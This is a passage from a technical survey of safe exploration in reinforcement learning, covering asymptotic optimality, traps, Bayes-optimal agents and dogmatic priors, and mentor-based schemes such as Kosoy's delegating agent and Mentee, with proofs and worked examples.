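is enough, for some constant C, to make the risk outweigh anything the agent could gain. The reward-maximising part of the agent is then never the first to bring about E, and leaves such firsts to trusted mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the price, which is that the agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones and so forgoes some harmless ones as well.

### How close to heaven the world may come

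The No Heaven assumption is weaker than it sounds. It lets the agent receive the maximal reward infinitely often, and for long stretches. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, the assumption holds if the agent misses one reward a day. The agent's value then stays below 1 by at least about $10^{-379}$, which is enough because the proof works with any fixed margin.

The assumption fails in the version of Heaven or Hell where action a always gives a reward of 1, because an agent there can take a for ever and no twin offers anything better. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose designers decide to give it near-maximal rewards for ever and build it to recognise this decision. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this amounts to freezing its policy.

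The same proof works for an agent that is only ε-optimal, except that the margin must be larger than ε. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the agent's value stays below 0.9 by some margin, it must still try everything, because in a twin with heaven it would fall more than 0.1 short of the optimum. If it already earns 0.95, no twin can offer more than another 0.05, so it may leave every other action untried. An ε-optimal agent can therefore survive if it finds a good enough policy before it finds a trap. Kim and Lee's AIQI doesn't have this protection, because it takes random actions at a fixed rate and so eventually carries out every plan by chance.

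### Is inaccessibility a loss?

Cohen and colleagues admit that a chess program unable to destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. They have in mind real-world agents, such as a person or an autopilot, that would have to lose most of their abilities before they could no longer destroy themselves. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen can endanger a patient.

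This is persuasive for an agent that has lost its means of acting, but the definition also covers agents that can still act. When the staff weld the gate shut, the robot may lose nothing it needs. A robot that permanently locks itself in a safe room, where it earns 0.9 per step, also counts as incapacitated, although it may be doing its job well.

An inaccessible event can still be likely. Suppose the gate is always open but the traffic thins out, so that driving through at step t is fatal with probability 1/t². This probability eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction is inaccessible. But a robot that drives through at every step from the second on has a 50% chance of being hit at some point. The definition also requires a fixed plan length k, so an event counts as inaccessible if the plans needed to bring it about keep getting longer.

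The theorem therefore leaves open whether some asymptotically optimal agents avoid destruction and incapacitation, but it shows that an agent's own caution can't be what keeps it alive. An agent can survive forever only if the means of destroying it disappear or fade in one of these ways.

### Which agents the result covers

Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents, even where the No Heaven assumption fails. They do not prove this claim, which is broader than their two theorems.

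The claim is correct for Inq because of how it explores. Consider a twin environment in which one more try of some plan produces a visible change, such as a blank screen. Until the agent makes that try, the ratio of its belief in the twin to its belief in the true environment stays the same. The information it expects from the plan therefore never falls below a fixed amount until then. But the information that Inq can expect from any plan goes to zero, so Inq must eventually make that try. The argument doesn't depend on reward, so it holds even in heaven. It also works for BayesExp in regular contexts, including for longer plans, where the theorem for weakly optimal agents has a gap.

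Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, which is all that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. The twin argument can be adapted to this standard for an action that is always available. If the agent earns at most 0.9 and has a probability p of never taking the action, its expected gap in the twin is eventually at least about 0.1p, so optimality in mean requires p to be zero. The argument can fail for rarer opportunities. If the gate opens at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time, it opens infinitely often, but the chance that it is open goes to zero. An agent can therefore pass it by forever and still be optimal in mean.

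| Agent | What the two theorems establish, given No Heaven | What follows from other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Inq | tries every plan in every recurring context | the same, even in heaven |
| BayesExp | tries every single action in regular contexts | tries every plan in regular contexts, even in heaven |
| Thompson sampling | nothing | takes every action that is always available, given No Heaven |
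| AIQI | nothing | tries every plan in every recurring context, even in heaven |

The theorem for strongly optimal agents has no condition on the discount. But Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal. If they are right, the theorem doesn't apply to any agent with an unbounded horizon.

### A theorem without a date

Neither theorem specifies when the agent will be destroyed, and real agents have finite lives. Since asymptotic optimality ignores any finite period, a designer could make any asymptotically optimal agent act with perfect caution for a billion years before it starts to explore. The theorems would still apply, but they would have no practical importance.

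The agent would be just as slow to find anything good, however. Until it tries an action, its history is the same whether the action is fatal or leads to heaven, so it can't try the action sooner in one case than in the other. A guarantee that sets a deadline for finding heaven therefore also sets one for the danger of trying a fatal action, as a calculation that is not from the literature shows.

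Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns 0.9 per step and can press an untried button at any time. Its designer guarantees that, if the button leads to heaven, the agent's gap at step 10,000 will be below 0.01 with probability 95%. An agent that has not yet pressed the button can have a gap this small only if it has at least an 89% chance of pressing it within the next 299 steps. So the probability that the agent has pressed the button by step 10,299 is at least 0.95 × 0.89, or about 85%. Until it presses the button, the agent behaves the same way if the button is fatal, so in that case it has at least an 85% chance of being dead by step 10,299.

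The order in which an agent explores also matters when it has a limited number of steps. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies an agent that collects no reward and has to learn how a maze-like environment works within a fixed number of steps. If it explores everywhere, it eventually enters a state it can't leave, and most likely never learns the rest of the maze. The best policy therefore avoids certain states at certain times, depending on how many steps remain. With one step left, the agent can risk being trapped because it has no further exploration to lose. An agent that has to be asymptotically optimal never reaches a last step, so it can't leave the dangerous experiments until the end.

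## Bayes-optimality as the standard where traps exist

An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in every environment in its class, however improbable, and this requirement is what drives it into traps. The obvious alternative is to let the probabilities count. On this proposal an agent does well if it is Bayes-optimal, which means that from each history h it follows the policy π with the highest expected value under its own beliefs:

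$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

This formula does not require mistakes to be reversible. A trap in environment ν lowers the value in ν of every policy that enters it, and the loss counts in proportion to the weight of ν. A best policy therefore exists in Heaven or Hell, as it does in a bandit, even though every policy in Heaven or Hell has linear regret.

The formula also determines how much information the agent should gather before acting. In the version of Heaven or Hell with a noisy test that is right two times out of three, the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 and equal prior weights keeps testing until one answer is ahead by four. This takes about 11 tests on average, leaves a 1 in 17 chance of going to Hell, and has an expected value of 0.848, compared with 0.5 for acting at once. Waiting for a lead of five would cut the risk to 1 in 33, but the extra delay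 would make the expected value slightly lower. At γ = 0.999 the agent waits for a lead of eight, and the risk is 1 in 257. (These figures are not from the literature.) Bayes-optimality is therefore not the same as safety, since the agent accepts a risk of ruin whenever avoiding it would lose more expected reward than it saves.

### When the agent stops exploring

The same weighing can end exploration. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and steps numbered from 0. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible i.

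At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. If it does, the agent can earn 1 forever. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step and then goes back to earning 1/2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of one test is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which is better than the 0.5 from never testing. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores early in its life.

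Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if another test were certain to succeed in all the remaining environments, its value would be at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because action 0 reveals nothing about action 1. The agent never tests again, and if action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, it goes on earning half of what it could.

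The same bound shows that the agent never tests again after a failed test at step 9 or later. With γ = 0.999, the agent stops testing after a failed test at step 999 or later. For every fixed γ, there is a step from which a single failed test permanently ends testing.

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI itself can also fall short of optimal, as can a Bayesian agent with any other fixed prior. In Leike's version of the theorem, for any class that contains all deterministic computable environments and any prior that gives each of them nonzero weight, there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent's gap is exactly 1/2 at every step from some time on. The agent fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality there.

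The proof starts from an environment μ with a safe action that gives reward 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads into a corridor without rewards. The later the agent enters the corridor, the longer it is, so entering at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

The agent eventually stops making such trips. If it continued forever, its estimate of the value of its own behaviour would become accurate in the long run, so at the start of a late trip it would expect almost nothing. But the weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ), because μ is deterministic and never makes a wrong prediction. Since the safe action is worth 1/2 in μ, the agent always expects at least w(μ)/2 from staying. If w(μ) is 0.01, for example, it stops making trips once it expects less than 0.005 from them. A second environment can copy μ until after the last trip and give a reward of 1 for the exploratory action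 from then on. The agent won't discover this reward because it makes no more trips.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It holds for every prior, although a bad prior can make AIXI's failure much worse. Some later summaries obscure how general the effect is. For instance, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to the possibility of choosing a bad prior.

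### Defect or good sense

Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) concludes that AIXI's behaviour, though suboptimal in a sense, is "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues agree. Given their theorem that enough exploration ends in destruction or incapacitation, it seems reasonable to them for an agent to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

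The defence fits the button that leads to ruin 99 times out of 100 better than it fits the numerical example. A designer who cares about the next million steps would want the agent to stop testing the button, but to keep testing in the numerical example, where a failed test loses half a unit of reward and does no other harm. The agent stops there because it discounts future reward steeply. After step 100, it believes that another test would lose 0.05 of value with probability 102/103 and gain at most 0.5 with probability 1/103.

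In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Cohen why it didn't simply conclude that Bayes-optimality should replace asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that little can be said about how far a Bayesian agent will explore or how much it will learn, because both depend on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one does, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right balance.

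Another participant looked for an intermediate standard, weak enough to allow survival but still useful, and found it hard to avoid returning to expected value. This happens as soon as one asks for strategies that do well across a probability distribution over environments, not just in the true one. The participant's best alternative was to compare the agent with the best strategy in a restricted set that excludes "just pick the absolute best answer". The obvious sets, such as all fast algorithms, don't exclude it, because they always contain a member that happens to pick the right answer.

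### A prior that predicts ruin

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on its prior. For any computable policy π, however bad, there is a prior over all computable environments that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected future reward from π stays above some small ε. The paper calls such a prior a *dogmatic prior*.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture gives ν most of the weight:

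$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi.$$

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of about 0.99. If the agent deviates from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so deviating has a value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π has the same value in ν as in ξ, so if that value is above 0.01, following π is the only optimal choice. Every environment in the original mixture keeps some weight, so the new prior still meets the formal requirement to exclude nothing.

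Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the two parts of the mixture, ν and ξ, disagree only about what happens after the agent deviates from π. While the agent follows π, both give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. A single positive reward after a deviation would refute ν, but the agent never deviates.

In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, for example, the agent may be stuck with a policy that gets every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. In a bandit, it may stay forever on any lever that pays something. In the prediction task, only an agent that looks a single step ahead is immune, because it disregards threats to future reward. For agents with a finite lifetime, the paper also constructs a prior under which all policies are equally good. In effect, a random string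 scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so its choices make no difference during its lifetime.

Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for sequence prediction, because switching languages changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but there is no such result for AIXI. The language behind the dogmatic prior can run any program of the original language with only $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of a program for π, so it is small if π is a simple policy such as "always do nothing". Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since a prior exists under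 which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

A comment in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on finding the one correct prior. During a "pure learning" phase, a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions, so that it learns it isn't in Hell. The first deviation would refute the environment ν, but not a variant of ν that starts punishing deviations only after the learning phase. And if one of the traps the agent expects is real, the operator needs to know which one, so as not to force the agent into it.

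Adding an exploration rule such as Thompson sampling also overcomes a dogmatic prior, but the agent then tries the actions it was right to fear as well as those it feared without reason.

### When the Bayes-optimal agent does learn

If some method learns to be optimal throughout a class of environments, even a dogmatic prior cannot stop the Bayes-optimal policy from doing so too. Hutter proved this result, the self-optimizing theorem, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). More precisely, suppose that for each step t there is a policy $\pi_t$, and that the gap of $\pi_t$ from step t on goes to zero in every environment in the class. Then the Bayes-optimal policy's gap also goes to zero in every environment in the class.

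The proof is short. Let μ be the true environment and h the history at step t. Then

$$w(\mu \mid h)\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_t}\right),$$

where $V_\nu^{\xi}$ is the value in ν of the Bayes-optimal policy. The first inequality only adds terms that can't be negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, and so the smallest weighted average gap. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption, and with probability 1 the weight of μ does not. If $\pi_t$ is within 0.0001 of optimal everywhere and μ has a weight of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy is within 0.01 of optimal in μ.

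Hutter applies the theorem to communicating MDPs. The policy $\pi_t$ discards everything the agent has learned, explores at random for a while, and then acts on its estimates. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the fraction of it spent exploring goes to zero, and so does the gap, from any starting point. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore learns to act optimally in all these MDPs, whatever its prior over them. For a finite class and a lifetime of $m$ steps known in advance, Hutter also shows that the average loss per step shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$. The comparison policy explores for about $m^{2/3}$ steps. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps in a lifetime of a million, with an average loss of about 0.01 per step.

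With geometric discounting, the argument fails even in these favourable environments, because fresh exploration always uses up a fixed share of the horizon and no suitable $\pi_t$ exists. As Leike notes, a dogmatic prior can then leave the agent's behaviour stuck even in an MDP without traps.

Real traps violate the theorem's assumption under any discount. For example, a button may lead to lasting reward in one environment and to ruin in another. Until the agent has pressed it, no policy is close to optimal in both environments, so the theorem does not apply to a class that contains both. For the same reason, it does not apply to AIXI's full class.

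The need to explore limits the theorem in another way, which Leike calls a source of great confusion. The theorem's conclusion holds on any history that satisfies its assumption. If the histories come from a policy that explores thoroughly, a Bayesian agent learns from them what is optimal. But an agent usually learns only from its own history, and the Bayes-optimal agent may explore too little. An agent cannot explore until its Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal and then switch to that policy, because it would need to know the true environment to tell when to switch.

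### The cost of computing it

Even with a good prior, a Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute because the agent has to plan for what it might learn, so its plans branch over future beliefs as well as future states. Arumugam and Singh note in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* that exact solutions are intractable and that much of the literature is therefore about approximations.

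Kosoy therefore sets a much weaker requirement. The prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, the algorithm may take time polynomial in the number of states, actions and hypotheses, and it only has to approach the Bayes-optimal value as γ goes to 1. Thompson sampling for MDPs, also known as posterior sampling, meets this standard when there are no traps but fails when there are, because given enough time it is nearly certain to enter them.

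Kosoy at first had no proof that every other fast algorithm would fail too. The known hardness results covered only random environments and exact optimality, and Kosoy published the problem as an open question. An answer then mostly settled it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for deterministic environments, so a polynomial-time solution would also give one for every problem in NP. Approximation is NP-hard too if the error must be below some constant divided by the number of hypotheses. According to Kosoy, checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

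A small construction (not Kosoy's) shows where the difficulty comes from. A robot must set 100 switches one after another, and then a machine starts. Each candidate environment has its own list of three settings, such as "switch 4 up". If the robot has made at least one setting on the true environment's list, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise 0 forever. A light comes on as soon as the robot makes a listed setting, but by then the robot is already safe, so the light never helps it choose.

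With N equally likely lists and a robot that barely discounts future reward, the expected value of a plan is the share of lists it satisfies. Deciding whether some plan satisfies all of them is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. If no plan does, the best one fails at least one of the N lists, so an algorithm that always came closer than 1/N to the best value would solve 3-SAT.

With a thousand hypotheses, a bound of this kind concerns a loss of only about 0.001, which would leave plenty of room for useful approximations. But Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT shows that it is NP-hard to find a plan that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the lists, even when some plan satisfies all of them. So a fast planner can't guarantee an expected value much above 0.875 in cases where 1 is possible. If the machine reset after each start, the problem would be easy, because the robot could try different settings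 until one worked.

These are worst cases, and they don't show that the priors people care about are hard. Kosoy wants, but does not yet have, a fast algorithm that guarantees a share of the Bayes-optimal value close to the largest share any fast algorithm can guarantee. It should also have low regret when there happen to be no traps, and lose little when the traps are small.

### Falling regret or expected value

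Kosoy and the researcher Jessica Taylor have debated which of the two standards should define intelligence. Kosoy began with a version of Heaven or Hell in which the agent has a minute to press one of two buttons and goes to Hell if it presses neither. A definition based on falling regret has to exclude at least one of the two possible environments, and Kosoy asked what assumption could do that.

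Taylor proposed excluding neither. The agent should have a fixed prior and do as well as it can by that prior, as AIXI does, and researchers should give up on optimality across a broad class of environments. Taylor thought that guarantees of eventual optimality suit bounded problems but can't apply to steering a civilisation. Learning theory might help people choose a good prior, but Taylor didn't expect it to produce an algorithm people would trust with large decisions.

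Kosoy had two objections besides the amount of computation required. The first is that a Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over imagined worlds, while intelligent creatures do well in the actual one, and a definition of intelligence should explain why. Taylor replied that evolution selects, from many priors, those that work, but granted that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't do so for agents with limited computing power.

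The second objection is what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". The hypothesis that lifting one's left arm leads to Hell is rather simple, so a prior that favours simplicity may give it enough weight that the agent never lifts its arm. Such a prior is dogmatic even though nobody designed it to be. Kosoy suspects that rationality includes a degree of optimism. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress. Their success is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss an experiment that had destroyed the world.

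Kosoy also pointed out that whether a prior contains a trap depends on how one divides it into hypotheses. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven, there is only one environment, and ending up in Hell is bad luck rather than a mistake. The agent's odds and expected value are the same as before, but its regret drops from linear to zero.

Taylor's standard does not depend on how the prior is divided into hypotheses, which counts in its favour. Kosoy later tried to make use of the choice of division. The same prior can often be divided in several ways, and some divisions may be learnable even if the original one isn't. Regret measured against a learnable division shows how fast the agent learns what it can learn safely.

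## Exploration limited by prior knowledge or guided by a mentor

How much an agent can learn safely depends on what information it has besides the results of trial and error. In Heaven or Hell it has no other information, so no algorithm does well. Designers can help the agent by building in some knowledge of the dangers or by giving it a mentor to ask.

### Knowledge the agent starts with

In a *constrained MDP*, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise reward while keeping the cost under a limit. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that an agent that knows the exact safety constraint can avoid the trap in Heaven or Hell. But for the agent to know this constraint, its designers must already have found every trap.

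Some algorithms start with less prior knowledge and satisfy a constraint that they don't know at first. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) says that two of these algorithms need a known policy that stays below the limit by some margin, periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe. The margin lets the agent explore. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.1 per episode, the known policy costs 0.04, and no policy costs more than 1. The agent can then try any policy in one episode out of 16, because (1/16 × 1) + (15/16 × 0.04) = 0.1. This is reasonable if a cost of 1 means a dented bumper. If it means the loss of the robot, the limit allows a 10% chance of that in every episode, and another episode is possible only after a reset.

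*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets the agent go wherever it can probably return from. The paper compares this to a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough that shutting it down would land it safely. The agent has a prior over how the environment works and may be recalled at a random time. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, according to the agent's beliefs, some return policy would bring it back to its starting state after the recall with probability at least δ.

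A single return policy has to serve for all the agent's hypotheses. Going somewhere is therefore unsafe if the agent is certain that there is a way back but doesn't know whether it is the left path or the right one, and the wrong path is a dead end. The agent would face Heaven or Hell on the way home. Averaging the hypotheses into one model hides such dangers. If a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability, then in the averaged model it opens half the time, and 20 attempts would almost certainly get the agent through, when the real chance is 1/2. A list of safe actions would not work either, because the danger of an action depends on what the agent does next. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and one that is certain to end in a trap begin with the same action.

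Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a δ-safe policy exists. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It does average the hypotheses, but it adds a correction, never positive, to the estimated chance of returning for every action with uncertain effects:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

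Here P is the unknown probability of moving to s′, and $\bar P$ is its average under the agent's beliefs. The correction is zero when the agent knows an action's outcome probabilities, even if the outcome is random. For the door, the correction is −1/2 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting through from nearly 1 to 0. The true chance is 1/2, so the condition is conservative in this case.

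The ability to return does not always make exploration safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests several methods for a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain with a crater and a hill. A version with a safety constraint but no requirement to preserve a way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. When the way back was the only requirement, the method treated every state as reachable, including those in the crater. The full method enforced both requirements and explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely.

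The agent has to learn about a place before going there, so its prior must link the places it has seen to those it hasn't. Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, but that much of it is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. An agent that can ask people for help doesn't need all of this knowledge written down for it.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

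Kosoy's agent can either act or *delegate*. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor, including how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that enters a trap;
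- it takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The second condition is mild. If there are four actions and none is a trap, a mentor that chooses at random meets it for any ε below 1/4.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but it checks each planned action against all the hypotheses it hasn't dropped. It takes the action if the mentor has some chance of taking it in the current state under every one of those hypotheses, and otherwise delegates to the mentor. An action that passes the check is safe as long as the agent hasn't dropped the true hypothesis, because the mentor, who never enters traps, might take the same action. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that an improbable one can't keep it delegating forever.

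In Heaven or Hell, the mentor always takes a in one environment and always takes b in the other. Suppose the agent draws the first environment and wants to take a. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes a, which refutes the other hypothesis, and the agent takes a by itself from then on. Delegating once lets the agent avoid a worst-case regret of at least T/2.

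The mentor can also help the agent do better than the mentor itself usually does, as in the following example (not Kosoy's). A familiar action gives a reward of 1/2. An untried action either gives 1 each time or leads to 0 for ever, and the agent considers both equally likely. The mentor takes the untried action 1% of the time if it is good and never if it is a trap. The agent delegates whenever it draws the hypothesis that the action is good. If the action is good, the agent sees the mentor take it after about 100 delegations on average, and from then on gets 1 per step, about twice the mentor's average reward. If the action is a trap, the mentor always chooses the familiar one, and the hypothesis that the untried action is good loses some weight with each delegation. With η = 0.01, the agent drops that hypothesis after 458 delegations and keeps to the familiar action. If the untried action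 is in fact good, there is a 1% chance that the mentor doesn't take it in 458 delegations and the agent drops the hypothesis wrongly.

Kosoy's agent can sometimes act safely in a state where it has never seen the mentor, because what the mentor does in one state may refute hypotheses about another. This rule is more lenient than the one Cohen and colleagues describe, in which the agent takes only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state.

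The agent delegates only a few times because each delegation is informative. It delegates only when hypotheses with a substantial total weight disagree about what the mentor might do, so observing the mentor's choice yields an expected information gain of order ηε. An agent that starts with N equally likely hypotheses can gain at most ln N in total, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times.

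Let ℓ be the number of steps between draws, |A| the number of actions, and κ the average over hypotheses of a quantity that measures how costly a nonfatal error can be. Kosoy proves that the average normalised regret, which lies between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\kappa}{\ell} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell \ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell \ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + |A|\right).$$

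The first term covers the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis. The second covers the rewards it may lose when it changes plans, the third covers its losses while it still draws wrong hypotheses, and the fourth covers the plans that delegation disrupts. If η is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and ℓ is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms are of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The number of delegations is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, except with a probability of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

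When γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead. Its normalised regret bound falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises only tenfold. But the bound's other factors are large. It grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1, it is uninformative until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 32 million steps, about a year at one step per second.

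An agent that always delegated would be just as safe, but it might learn nothing useful. In a bandit, a mentor that pulls levers at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegates to it never does better than random.

### Mentee

Kosoy's proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues remove these limits with an agent called Mentee, but lose some of the safety. It considers all computable environments and a countable class of policies that the mentor might be following. Whenever it doesn't defer to the mentor, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

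Mentee chooses when to defer much as Inq chooses when to explore, except that it counts what it expects to learn by watching the mentor. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that it expected, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps. This includes information about the mentor's policy as well as about the environment. Let $q_{m,k}$ be $\eta V_{m,k}/m$ or 1, whichever is smaller, where η is now a constant that sets how eager Mentee is to learn from the mentor. Its probability of deferring at step t, with steps numbered from 0, is

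$$\beta_t = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \dots + q_{m,j}}{m^2(m+1)},$$

where j is m − 1 or t, whichever is smaller.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon. With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, or more exactly,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\right) \ge 0.$$

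The prior has finite entropy, so the amount Mentee expects to learn from the mentor eventually falls close to zero. At that point, Mentee accurately predicts what the mentor's policy would earn and what it will earn itself. It follows the policy with the highest predicted value, which is at least the predicted value of the mentor's policy. The mentor need not be good at the task, and Mentee may do better than the mentor.

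Both values start from the history that Mentee has produced. If Mentee falls into a trap, the theorem compares it with a mentor in the same trap, who would do no better. The guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, therefore doesn't count the losses from falling into a trap.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0.9 and Mentee is 95% confident that pressing a button leads to a reward of 1 for ever, but the button actually leads to 0. The mentor knows this and never presses it. Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so even after seeing the mentor refuse a thousand times, it has learned nothing about what the button does. It presses the button the first time it acts for itself. Kosoy's agent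 would delegate to the mentor, as long as it still took seriously a hypothesis in which the mentor avoids the button because it is a trap.

Mentee may not even ask in time. At step 0 each numerator has a single term, which can't exceed 1, so the probability of deferring is at most $\sum_m 1/(m^2(m+1)) = \pi^2/6 - 1$, or about 0.64, however much there is to learn. If Mentee considers only the two environments of Heaven or Hell, and both are equally likely, it makes its first choice alone at least 35% of the time, with nothing to go on. In at least one of the two environments it therefore has an 18% chance or more of starting in Hell. (The button and this calculation are not from the paper.)

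Cohen and colleagues also ran a small preliminary test of an approximate version of Mentee, using a 10 × 10 grid like the one they had used to test Inq, but with traps added. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

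The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps, which is unsurprising because they had no mentor. Comparing Mentee with its mentor is more informative, because it shows that the agent can learn from a guide who is safe but aimless. The test also favored Mentee because the mentor's policy was among those it considered.

### Infinitely many states

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian agents need a posterior that is usually intractable, and that when there are finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask the mentor about all of them. A real agent will probably never see the same state twice. Their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, since revised, therefore lets the state be any point in an n-dimensional space. The MDP may be multichain, so it may contain traps. Nothing resets the agent, and it never observes rewards. Regret again compares the agent with the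 mentor, who acts in a separate run.

The agent can transfer an answer from one state to a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. For some number L and all states s and s′,

$$\left\lVert P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \right\rVert_{TV} \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert,$$

where $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in s and P gives the probabilities of the next state. The left side compares two actions in the same state, the one the mentor would take there and the one it would take in s′. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that these actions give to any set of next states. If s and s′ are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's answer from s′ changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001L.

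The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. An example problem has a million steps, states on a line of length 1, L = 1, two actions, and a mentor who follows one of 32 policies that the agent knows.

The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step. The agent can follow the majority of the policies that fit all the mentor's answers so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of these policies, so the agent errs at most five times. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor at each step with probability k/T and learns only from the steps where it asks. This multiplies the bound on expected errors by at most T/k. With k = 31,623, the agent makes at most 158 errors on average.

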